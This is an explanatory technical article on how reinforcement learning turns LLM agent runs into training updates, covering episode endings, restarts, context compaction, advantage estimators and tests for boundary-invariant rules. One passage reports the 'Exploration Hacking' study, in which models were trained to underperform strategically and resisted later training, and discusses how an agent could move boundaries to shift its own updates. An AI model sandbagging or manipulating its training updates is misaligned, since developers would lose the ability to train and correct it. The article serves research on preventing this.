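# How an AI agent's control over episode endings, restarts and context summaries changes its own training updates

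## How an agent's run becomes a training update

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the outcome and making the actions that came before a good score more likely. Developers of large language models use it to train agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task over many steps by writing text, calling tools such as a search engine or a terminal, and reading the results. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), such tasks take from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

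Training software usually cuts a record of that length into pieces and gives each piece a reward, a weight in the update, and a measure of how much better than expected it went. Some agents can influence where the cuts fall by ending an attempt, starting again, asking the software to condense their context, or writing the summary from which they continue. These actions affect how their training updates are calculated, separately from whether they solved the task. The size of the effect depends on details of the update rule, so this section explains the rule first.

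### From a task to a recorded run

A run, or rollout, is everything the agent generates and observes between receiving a task and getting its final score. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source training framework from NVIDIA with a typical training cycle. The agent sends a request to a rollout engine, which generates tokens with the model's current weights. A server between the two stores the exact tokens and their log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it when sampling it. The agent keeps calling tools and the model until the task ends, then returns a reward. Finished runs go into a queue. The trainer takes a batch from the queue, updates the weights, and copies them back into the engine.

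The reward is often a single number at the end of a run, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The return of a token is the sum of all rewards that come after it, so with one final reward and no discounting, every token in a run has the same return. Zhang points out that under methods that score whole episodes, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

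A run also contains a lot of text that the model did not write, such as the task description and tool outputs. The trainer excludes this text from the update with a loss mask, which marks each token 1 if it counts and 0 if it does not. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, puts a 0 on everything the database returned. Without the mask, tokens that the model never chose would enter the gradient, and training would push the model to predict table rows. Masked tokens stay in the context because later steps depend on them.

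Whether a token is masked depends on what produced it, and the message's role label can be misleading. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a training system from Alibaba, therefore also masks text that is labeled as the assistant's but came from the harness, the software that runs the agent and assembles its context.

### The policy gradient

Researchers call the model, seen as a rule for choosing actions, a policy. Write $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, or $p_t$ for short, for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $a_t$ after context $s_t$. The estimate of the policy gradient, in the form that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use for a batch of $N$ episodes, is

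$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{episodes}}\ \sum_{t}\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t.$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log p_t$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the token's log-probability. It is multiplied by the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, a negative one makes it less likely, and its size scales the update. An episode here is the stretch of activity over which the algorithm adds up reward.

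Using the raw return instead of the advantage would still give the right gradient on average, but the gradient would be noisy. If the agent solves a task nine times in ten, rewards of 1 and 0 would reinforce nearly everything it does, including its mistakes in successful runs, and failures would contribute nothing. Subtracting a baseline, here the expected outcome of 0.9, turns a success into +0.1 and a failure into −0.9.

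Subtracting a baseline is safe on one condition: its value must already be fixed when the model draws the token. It may depend on the task, on earlier tokens and on earlier tool output, but not on the draw itself. Under that condition $b$ is a constant for the purpose of averaging over possible tokens, and its total contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

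The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Schulman and colleagues prove the same for any function of the states and actions that precede the token.

A baseline that depends on the agent's choice can bias the update. Suppose an agent chooses "submit" with probability 0.7 and "restart" with probability 0.3. The derivative of the choice's log-probability with respect to the model's raw score for "restart" is 0.7 when the agent draws "restart" and −0.3 when it draws "submit". If the baseline is 0.5 in both cases, its average contribution is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0. If the baseline is 0.5 after "restart" and 0 after "submit", the average is 0.105. Because the baseline is subtracted, the update pushes "restart" down by that amount on average, even if both choices earn the same reward. An agent whose token moves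 a boundary may well change the baseline for that same token, and then the proof that the baseline adds no bias no longer applies.

### A group of runs as the baseline: GRPO

Where does the expected outcome come from? One answer is to let the agent attempt the same task several times and use the average reward. This is the idea of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. For a group of $G$ runs with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, every token $t$ of run $i$ gets the advantage

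$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare outcomes. If one run in four succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four runs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. In that case, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero (*OR Else*, 2026).

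The group mean does not strictly satisfy the condition on baselines, because it includes the run's own reward, which depends on the run's tokens. Subtracting the mean, by itself, only shrinks the expected gradient without changing its direction. This is because $r_i$ minus the group mean equals $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between $r_i$ and the mean of the *other* runs, which are independent of this run's tokens. With four runs, the expected gradient shrinks to three quarters of its size. The standard deviation also depends on the run's own reward, and that dependence does not reduce to a constant factor.

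### Reusing a batch: the PPO objective

GRPO takes its update rule from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several updates from one batch, although after the first of them the model is no longer the one that produced the data. Their remedy uses the ratio $\rho_t=p_t/p_t^{\text{old}}$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the current model gives to the token and $p_t^{\text{old}}$ the probability that the token had when the older model drew it. The objective for each token is

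$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

At the start, the ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 20% more likely than it was at the start, and a token with negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the objective averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping.

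The recording server keeps log-probabilities so that the ratio can be computed. During a long run, the trainer may replace the weights while the agent is still working, so that one run mixes tokens from different versions of the model. Hu and colleagues keep each token's original log-probability for this case.

### A critic as the baseline: GAE

PPO usually obtains its advantages from a critic, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from the current context. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction before token $t$. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper by Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, starts from the amount by which the prediction has to change after one step:

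$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

Both parameters lie between 0 and 1. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the rewards that actually followed rather than on the critic's next prediction. At $\lambda=0$ the advantage is $\delta_t$, which has little noise but includes any error in the critic's predictions. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual discounted return minus $V(s_t)$.

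Suppose an episode has three tokens and a reward of 1 after the last, with $\gamma=1$ and critic predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing follows the last token, so the prediction after it is 0.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

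Setting the value after the last token to zero is appropriate for a termination, where no further reward is possible. If a limit cuts off an unfinished task, which is called a truncation, implementers may use the critic's prediction instead.

Setting $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient however good the critic is, while setting $\lambda$ below 1 biases it only where the critic is wrong. In the 2015 paper's robot experiments, $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. These values need adjusting for language agents. Since 0.99 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.00004, a success 1,000 tokens later would barely affect a token's update except through the critic. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which trains coding agents, sets $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=1-1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the length of the response. For a 20,000-token response, $\lambda$ is about 0.99997, and the last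 $\delta$ contributes to the first token's update at roughly half its weight.

The choice between a group and a critic is partly practical. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic because it is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token is scored. Li and colleagues went back to a critic for long tasks. A group has to wait for its slowest run. In one of Wang and colleagues' workloads, with groups of 16, runs took 1.93 hours on average, while the slowest run in each group averaged 2.96 hours. A critic can also evaluate each context separately, which a single average for the whole run cannot do.

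### Compaction

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and long tasks exceed this limit. Compaction replaces the long context with a summary, and the run continues from there. In the system of Li and colleagues, the software appends an instruction to summarize when fewer than 10,240 tokens of room remain. The policy writes the summary, and a new context begins with the system prompt, the summary and normally the last two turns word for word. If the new window also fills up, the process repeats, and the next summary covers the previous summary and everything since, as *RECAP* (2026) describes. Other systems give the agent a tool to start compaction itself.

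When an agent rewrites its history, the trainer's record of the run splits in two. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) describes this as a problem of causal order, because the run is no longer one sequence in which each token follows from all the text before it. Joining the parts would train the model on actions paired with a context it never saw. Hu and colleagues therefore compare each new request with the stored tokens. If the request begins with those tokens, the server appends to the current piece. Otherwise, the agent has rewritten its history, and the server starts a new piece. The report calls each piece a segment. A segment enters the update as one training sample and usually corresponds to one context window.

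A summary appears twice in the record, once where the policy writes it and again where the harness inserts it at the top of the next window. Its tokens can count in the update where the policy wrote them, but Wang and colleagues mask out the inserted copy and treat it only as context.

### Four kinds of boundary

A task, an episode, a context window and a training sample can each end at a different point, so the word "end" causes much confusion in this field. Papers also use "episode" differently. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) uses it for the stretch between two context resets, while in *AgentJet* (2026), a framework for training agents, an episode contains many separate model calls and ends only when the whole execution ends.

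A task ends when the work is complete or has failed for good, and nothing the agent does can still change the score. The training algorithm determines when an episode ends, which is the point where it stops adding up reward. This need not be when the task ends. If an agent abandons an attempt and starts again on the same problem, a designer can count each attempt as a separate episode or count them all as one. Wang and colleagues treat the whole task, including retries, as one episode.

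A context window ends when the model's input text stops growing and other text replaces it. The task continues, and in most systems so does the episode. In one run that Wang and colleagues analyze, the agent's task was to build a Python software kit from a written specification. The run involved 636 requests to the model and produced ten context paths. Two working paths and one summary came from the main agent, and six working paths and one summary came from sub-agents handling parts of the job. The main agent's last recorded path ends with another delegation, so even the final window in the log does not mark a finished task.

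The training code decides where a training sample ends, which need not be where the episode ends. The original PPO cuts experience into fixed-length samples much shorter than an episode and uses the critic's prediction at the cut in place of the rewards that follow. *Agent World Model* (2026) splits a run of $T$ turns into $T$ samples, because its agent sees only a sliding window of recent history and each sample has to match what the agent saw. *AgentJet* instead merges a model call into a longer one if the longer one begins with the shorter call's full text. A run of 64 turns can therefore enter the update as 64 samples or as one, with the same tokens and the same reward.

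With compaction, the end of a context window is normally also the end of a training sample. *Traverse* (2026), which trains web-search agents, states that every context reset makes a new training sample out of part of the run. An agent that influences its context windows therefore has some influence over its training data. How much influence it has depends on the segmentation rule, the full procedure that turns a recorded run into segments and gives each one an advantage and a weight.

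### Four runs on one task

A small invented example will serve to compare such rules. An agent attempts one coding task four times, and the four runs form a GRPO group. Runs A and B pass the tests and earn 1; runs C and D fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is also 0.5, and so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (This takes the standard deviation over the four runs as a complete population. Software that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ would give ±0.87, and *OR Else* lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends.)

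The agent generates 20,000 tokens of work in every run. Runs A and C fit into one context window. Run B has two compactions and run D has three, and each compaction adds a 2,000-token summary, which belongs to the segment it closes.

| Run | Reward | Advantage | Segments | Working tokens | Summary tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| B | 1 | +1 | 3 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 24,000 |
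| C | 0 | −1 | 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 4 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 26,000 |

The totals count only tokens with a 1 in the loss mask, so they exclude tool output and summaries reinserted as context. Runs with equal amounts of generated work can still have different numbers of segments, for example because tool output takes up room in the window or because the agent can call for compaction. Within each pair, A and B or C and D, the runs did the same amount of work for the same reward, so any difference in how an update treats them comes from the boundaries and the summaries.

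## Which boundaries an agent can move, and what a rule must guarantee

In classic reinforcement learning, the environment ends the episode when the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of steps. A language model usually ends its own episode by emitting an end-of-sequence token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the policy therefore determines the length of an episode, which also affects how the policy learns. An agent with tools can create several more kinds of boundary, and the software around it creates others.

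### Who creates a boundary, and what the record shows

The table lists the common events. Systems differ, so the last two columns describe usual practice.

| Event | Who decides | Entry in the record | What the update takes from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting an answer | The agent | Termination and a final reward | The reward, and a value of zero afterwards |
| Giving up | The agent | Termination, usually with reward 0 | The same as for a failed submission |
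| Turn or token limit | The designer sets the limit; the agent's pace decides when the run reaches it | Truncation or termination | Zero reward, a critic's prediction, or a loss mask over the run |
| Sandbox timeout | The software's clock, though the agent picks the commands | Error status or truncation | A failure, or nothing if the trainer drops the run |
| Restart | The agent or a search procedure | New attempt number | Which attempts share a return and a baseline |
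| Compaction call | The agent | New context window and a summary | The number and length of the segments |
| Opening or closing a sub-task | The agent | New branch with a link to its parent | Whether the branch inherits the reward and counts in the baseline |
| Scheduler's cut | The training software | Unfinished status and model version | Nothing until the run ends |

Differences in tokenization can create a boundary that nobody chose. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a training framework in which the harness exchanges text with the model while the trainer stores tokens. The model may write the word "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", and the next request may contain the same word as "hav" and "ing". The stored tokens then no longer match the beginning of the new request, so the trainer starts a new sample. In the paper's coding experiments, only 36% of runs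 stayed in one sample, and the average run produced 2.4 samples, counting splits from all causes.

The advantage calculation depends on how a boundary is recorded. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), a library for computing advantages on graphics processors, distinguishes terminations and truncations from the edge of a recording window, where the episode continues but the stored data stop. At both a truncation and a window edge, a prediction replaces the missing part. In all three cases, GAE prevents anything after the cut from affecting the advantages of the tokens before it.

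The three-token episode from the GAE example has critic predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and a final reward of 1, with both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ equal to 1. Suppose the software cuts the episode after token 2.

| How the software marks the cut | Advantage of token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncation or window edge, with the prediction 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
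| Termination | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

In every row, the agent took the same actions and succeeded. With the wrong flag, the update discourages the first two tokens of a successful run.

Group methods such as GRPO have no critic to bootstrap from, but the way an episode ends can still affect the update through the reward and the loss mask. *Budget Internalization* (2026) compares four treatments of a run that hits its token limit: a reward of zero, removal from the update, a gradual length penalty, and a forced answer. Timeouts need their own category, because a crashed test server does not show that the agent's code was wrong. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report on a model trained with a system called TeleGym, separates missing scores and evaluation failures from valid unsuccessful attempts and includes only acknowledged task outcomes in a group.

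### Scheduler cuts

In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve competition mathematics with a code interpreter. Runs on hard problems averaged about 24,000 tokens and 27 tool calls, and a few very long runs would have delayed the whole batch. The scheduler therefore generates each run in segments of at most 24,000 tokens and 24 tool calls.

In each training iteration, the scheduler draws tasks from a pool of new problems and a pool of unfinished runs, and generates one instalment for each. A run then goes to the trainer if the model has emitted its end token or the run has reached an overall limit, which started at 48,000 tokens and 48 calls and later rose to 96,000 and 96. Otherwise it returns to the unfinished pool. The trainer compares the final rewards of eight runs on the same problem and computes one advantage for each whole run. A run that took three instalments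 therefore gets the same advantage as it would have got in one, so an instalment is not a segment in the sense used here.

The agent still influences where these cuts fall, because writing more or calling more tools ends an instalment sooner. The reward encourages tool calls by giving a correct answer an extra 0.1 plus 0.01 per call, up to a cap. During training, the average number of calls rose from 27 to 31. The extra calls move the cuts, but moving a cut does not change any advantage.

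Interrupting a run can still affect which version of the model writes the rest of it. In *TeleChat to Xing4*, interrupting an unfinished run does not by itself give it a final reward or admit it to training. An optional filter removes any run containing data from model versions that are too old, along with the rest of its group. With that filter on, an agent that takes longer would be more likely to have its run and its group's other runs excluded from the update.

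Other schedulers end runs permanently. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stopping a run early changes what enters training, so each method has to specify how an incomplete run contributes. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stops a run when a running estimate of its mistakes rises significantly above its expected level, and records the run as a failure. The software decides when to stop, but it calculates the estimate from the model's own token probabilities. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops whole groups of runs partway, an average of 106 out of 600 in its experiment. According to the survey of rollout efficiency, the method stops a group when its runs have become too similar to be informative, and how similar they are depends on the policy.

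Even accidental interruptions depend partly on the agent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) observes that an agent that struggles with a task runs for longer and so has more chances to meet a service failure. If evaluators replaced only the interrupted runs, they would mostly replace difficult ones and overstate the agent's performance. The paper's remedy is to discard the entire batch of tasks and run it again. This observation concerns evaluation, but a trainer that silently drops crashed runs would also remove mostly difficult ones from its data.

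### How a boundary can affect learning

Control over when an episode ends affects training most directly through the reward. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that guides a model's reasoning within a budget. If the reward is correctness (1 or 0) minus a penalty for exceeding the budget, the controller can avoid the penalty by stopping early on questions it has not solved. Suppose that continuing would solve a question with probability 0.2 and incur an expected penalty of 0.3. The expected reward is then −0.1 for continuing and 0 for stopping, so even a perfectly accurate gradient would teach the controller to stop. The reward therefore has to change, and the paper adds a penalty for wrong answers that grows with the unused budget.

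A boundary can also distort the gradient estimate even when the reward does not depend on it. He et al. give an example with two runs, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The mean reward is 1/2, but if the successful run becomes three training samples and the software averages over samples, the mean is 3/4.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyzes the same effect for software that averages over turns. Let $q$ be the share of successful runs in a group, and let $\Delta$ be the mean number of turns in failed runs divided by the mean number in successful ones. The average reward over turns is

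$$\mu_{\text{turn}}=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\Delta}.$$

With rewards of 0 and 1 and a mean of $p$, GRPO gives a success the advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If half the runs succeed and the failed ones are twice as long, weighting runs by length lowers the mean from 1/2 to 1/3. Successes then get +1.41 instead of +1, and failures get −0.71 instead of −1. Extra turns in failed runs therefore weaken the correction for failing, even though the agent earns no reward for taking them.

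Length can have a similar effect even when the software computes advantages over whole runs. *SPO++* (2026) shows that when length and success are related, advantages that sum to zero over runs generally do not sum to zero over tokens. In the four example runs, the successful pair has 44,000 tokens and the failed pair has 46,000, a difference that comes entirely from the summaries. The average advantage per token is therefore (44,000 − 46,000)/90,000, or about −0.022.

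Third, a model might know the training rule and deliberately use it. The closest evidence is about exploration. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform strategically, and some of these models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out the suppressed abilities. Because the resistance was trained in, the experiment shows that it is possible, but not that it arises by itself. In a separate test, current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration when they had enough information about their training. Jang and colleagues also found that monitoring could detect the fine-tuned models and that further supervised training quickly restored their abilities.

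There appears to be no documented case of a model deliberately using episode endings, restarts or compaction to influence its updates. Careful boundary rules are therefore needed mainly because rewards and estimation errors can affect updates without any intent by the model. A rule that removes the estimation errors would also give a model that did have such intent fewer ways to act on it.

### Three possible guarantees

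**Boundaries outside the agent's influence.** If an agent's actions can't affect where a boundary falls, they can't change its training updates by moving that boundary. Few real boundaries meet this standard. For example, software might compact the context at 60,000 tokens while the agent receives 2,000 tokens of tool output per turn. Ignoring the space that summaries take up, an agent that writes 1,000 tokens per turn reaches the threshold every 20 turns, and one that writes 2,000 reaches it every 15. Over 60 turns, the second agent's context is compacted four times instead of three. The agent also affects the length of the tool output, for example by printing a whole file instead of ten lines.

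An agent can still move a boundary that is set by counting turns instead of tokens. In *SPROUT* (2026), which trains software engineering agents, one turn can contain several tool calls, so an agent that bundles its calls does more work before reaching a turn limit. Clock time also depends on which commands the agent runs. A threshold leaves the agent some control over the boundary, but less than agent-triggered compaction does, because moving the boundary takes many tokens rather than one tool call.

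SPROUT comes closer to giving the agent control over restarts. Its software can resume an earlier attempt from any recorded point between turns, and a verifier-guided procedure picks the point. The agent does not choose when to restart, but its earlier actions determine which states it can restart from.

**Boundary-invariance.** A designer can instead accept that the agent moves boundaries and make the calculation insensitive to them. Let $m$ be one placement of the boundary markers in a batch and $m'$ another, with the same tokens, contexts and rewards. Write $w_k(m)$ for the weight of token $k$ and $\hat A_k(m)$ for its advantage. A rule is boundary-invariant if

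$$w_k(m)\,\hat A_k(m)=w_k(m')\,\hat A_k(m')$$

for every token and every pair of placements. He and colleagues argue for this property on the ground that sample counts often reflect accidents such as retokenization, which should not change either the baseline or a run's weight in the loss. Boundary-invariance does nothing about a reward that favors early stopping, since the reward stays the same when the markers move.

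A designer should treat ending an attempt as an ordinary action, because submitting or giving up changes what can happen next. The tokens that end the attempt should stay in the update, and their return should reflect everything the agent lost by stopping. The same principle can apply to limits. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tells the agent in each prompt how many turns remain. A run that uses them up without success gets a success reward of zero, and in the PPO version it stays in the update with a value of zero after the last turn, so wasting turns counts against the agent.

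The boundary-invariance guarantee suits boundaries that only organize the data, such as when retokenization splits a sample, while the full-cost guarantee suits those that end the agent's opportunities. Compaction needs both because it creates a new sample and changes the context in which the agent continues.

### Testing a rule by moving the markers

A developer can test for boundary-invariance on stored runs, without training a model:

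1. Take a batch with complete groups. Keep the tokens, the context in which the model generated each token, the loss masks, the rewards, and the run and group identifiers.
2. Run the actual training code up to the loss and save the weight times the advantage for every generated token.
3. Move the markers in some runs by splitting one segment or counting two segments as one. Change nothing else.
4. Run the code again and compare every token in the batch, including those in runs whose markers did not move.

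If any value differs by more than rounding error, the rule is not boundary-invariant. Even when the rule counts two segments as one, the trainer must not feed the model a joined text that it never saw. He et al. warn about a related shortcut, in which software merges two calls by replacing the tokens of an earlier response. The trainer then evaluates the next response in a different context from the original. They also recommend keeping all samples of a run in the same optimizer update. Otherwise a moved marker could put some tokens into a later update, after the model has changed.

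To apply the test to the four example runs, suppose run B has three segments of 8,000 tokens each and run D has four of 6,500 each. In the test, run B counts as one segment instead of three. The table gives weight times advantage for one token, in millionths, before and after this change.

| Rule | Token in A | Token in B | Token in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline over segments, equal weight per token | 12.4 → 17.6 | 12.4 → 17.6 | −9.9 → −7.0 |
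| Baseline over runs, equal weight per segment | 5.6 → 7.1 | 13.9 → 6.0 | −17.1 → −22.0 |
| Baseline over runs, equal weight per token | 11.1 → 11.1 | 11.1 → 11.1 | −11.1 → −11.1 |
| Baseline over runs, equal weight per run | 12.5 → 12.5 | 10.4 → 10.4 | −9.6 → −9.6 |

The first rule fails because the change reduces successes from four of nine segments to two of seven, which lowers the baseline from 0.44 to 0.29 and changes the advantages in all four runs. The second rule has a stable baseline but fails because a token's weight depends on the number of segments. The other two rules pass. GAE with a window edge at each marker fails whenever $\lambda$ is above zero and the critic's later predictions still have to change. In the three-token example, the edge lowered the first token's advantage from 0.5 to 0.3.

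These failures can occur in existing training frameworks. According to He and colleagues, slime and AReaL compute the baseline over samples, while verl Uni-Agent and Polar compute it over runs. They trained a coding agent under each of the first, third and fourth rules in the table, and the validation rewards were 35.0%, 33.1% and 38.2%, respectively. Fixing the baseline alone did not help, and the best result came from also giving each run equal weight. The held-out set has about 400 tasks, so the drop from 35.0% to 33.1% would be only about eight tasks. The experiment gives some support to the fourth rule, but it does not show that boundary-invariance by itself improves an agent.

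### What the test misses

The test keeps the text fixed, but a real compaction changes what the agent sees next. If the summary omits an error message, the agent may repeat a mistake it would have avoided with the full context. A boundary-invariant rule can therefore still teach an agent to compact more or less often by reinforcing whichever choice leads to better results, and designers usually want it to.

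Keeping the text fixed also hides the effects of length. When each run has equal weight, a token in run D counts for 23% less than a token in run C, because D's summaries add 6,000 tokens and the software spreads the same total weight over the longer run. Moving the markers does not reveal this, since both versions contain the summary tokens.

The test also does not change how a run ended. A rule with overlong filtering, which leaves truncated runs out of the update, can therefore pass even though the ending decides whether any of the run's tokens count. A developer can check this separately by changing only the label of the ending and rerunning the training code. If the update changes, the label matters, and the developer can then find out whether the agent can choose between the labels. The change is not necessarily an error, because finished and interrupted tasks call for different treatment.

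Measuring the effect of a real boundary requires new runs. A developer could save the state of the agent and its environment just before a compaction, continue several times with the compaction and several times without it, and compare the final rewards. The saved state has to fall between turns. As *SPROUT* explains, an agent commits to all the tool calls of a turn at once, so a state saved partway through a turn has no matching context from which the model could continue.

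## What value to give an episode that the agent ends itself

When an agent submits an answer or gives up, the training code has to assign a value to whatever would have followed, and most code assigns zero. The usual justification is that the end of an episode can be treated as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and in which every further reward is zero.

If stopping is given a value of zero, training favors stopping when the rewards the agent would still have collected sum to a negative number on average, as with the reasoning controller in the previous section, and favors delay when the sum is positive. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step changes the return of a $T$-step episode by $cT$. If all episodes have the same length, every return changes by the same amount and the baseline removes the change. If the agent chooses $T$, the constant can change which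 behavior earns most.

A single reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else mostly avoids the problem, since continuing can never be worth less than zero. The problem returns when a designer penalizes failure. *MAGE* (2026), which trains language agents on games and other tasks, gives +10 for a success, −10 for a failure and 0 for an episode without a clear result. If we ignore its smaller penalties, an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $20p-10$ for playing to the end. When $p$ is below 0.5, the agent would score higher on average by leaving the episode unresolved, if it can. This calculation does not show that the trained agents did so.

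### The diagnosis from imitation learning

Researchers first worked out the effect in detail for programs that learn by imitating an expert. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert, and the learner gets a higher reward for actions that look more like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, while another, $\log D$, is never positive. Both rank individual actions in the same order, but when everything after the end of the episode counts as zero, $-\log(1-D)$ favors long episodes (survival bias) and $\log D$ favors short ones (termination bias).

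Their smallest example has three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, earning rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's return is 0.77. An agent that steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing earns nothing for that step but collects the 0.30 twice, so its return is 1.06. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived a more general condition. Suppose every expert action earns the same positive reward and every other action earns zero. Looping forever just before the goal then gives a higher return than reaching it whenever $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)>1$, which holds for any discount factor above about 0.62.

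The bias can also be mistaken for learning. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every action earned the same positive reward, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep hopping without falling. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. On tasks in which a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, agents trained with the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

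Their remedy is to learn a reward $r_{\text{abs}}$ for the absorbing state instead of assuming that it is zero. If the last step itself earns $r_{\text{last}}$, the return from that step becomes

$$R_{\text{last}}=r_{\text{last}}+(\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\cdots)\,r_{\text{abs}}=r_{\text{last}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\text{abs}}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 99, so a learned reward of −0.01 per step after the end lowers the return by 0.99. The closed formula was unstable in practice, so Kostrikov and colleagues instead stored an extra transition from the absorbing state to itself. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

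In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tests from this diagnosis. Each has three states and a horizon of 10 steps. The agent can alternate between two states until the horizon, or move to the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode. The researchers trained three implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each.

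| Implementation | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL_IM and GAIL_SB | Expert level | Worse than random |
| GAIL_FU | Worse than random | Expert level |

All three are meant to be the same algorithm, and a team that ran only one of the two tasks would have misjudged at least one of them. Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns a reward from comparisons between pieces of behavior. Its implementation ignored that some pieces ended early and gave every piece the same reward. The reward model therefore stayed at its random starting values, and the agent reached expert level in some runs and random level in others. A developer can build a similar pair of tasks for a language agent, with one task in which stopping is right and a matching one in which it is wrong.

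One learned value for all endings may still be too coarse. In a grid task that Jena and colleagues used, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. An agent with a learned absorbing-state reward succeeded 26% of the time, about the same as picking a door at random. With the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative, success rose to 97%. These figures are rough because they come from three seeds with 20 recorded episodes each and from a modified version of the 2018 algorithm.

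The two papers disagree about that two-signed reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found that it is mostly negative at first, because an untrained learner is easy to tell from an expert, and that agents therefore often end episodes early. Jena and colleagues' argument for the reward assumes a perfect discriminator and an agent able to follow the expert, and early training has neither. But their point about the doors applies to language agents regardless of which paper is right about the reward. A correct submission, a wrong one and a decision to give up all end the episode, and each needs its own value.

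Another option is to give all the reward at the end of the episode. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) rewarded an instruction-following agent only at the last step, partly to avoid survival bias. Most language-agent training already works this way, unless someone adds a per-step penalty.

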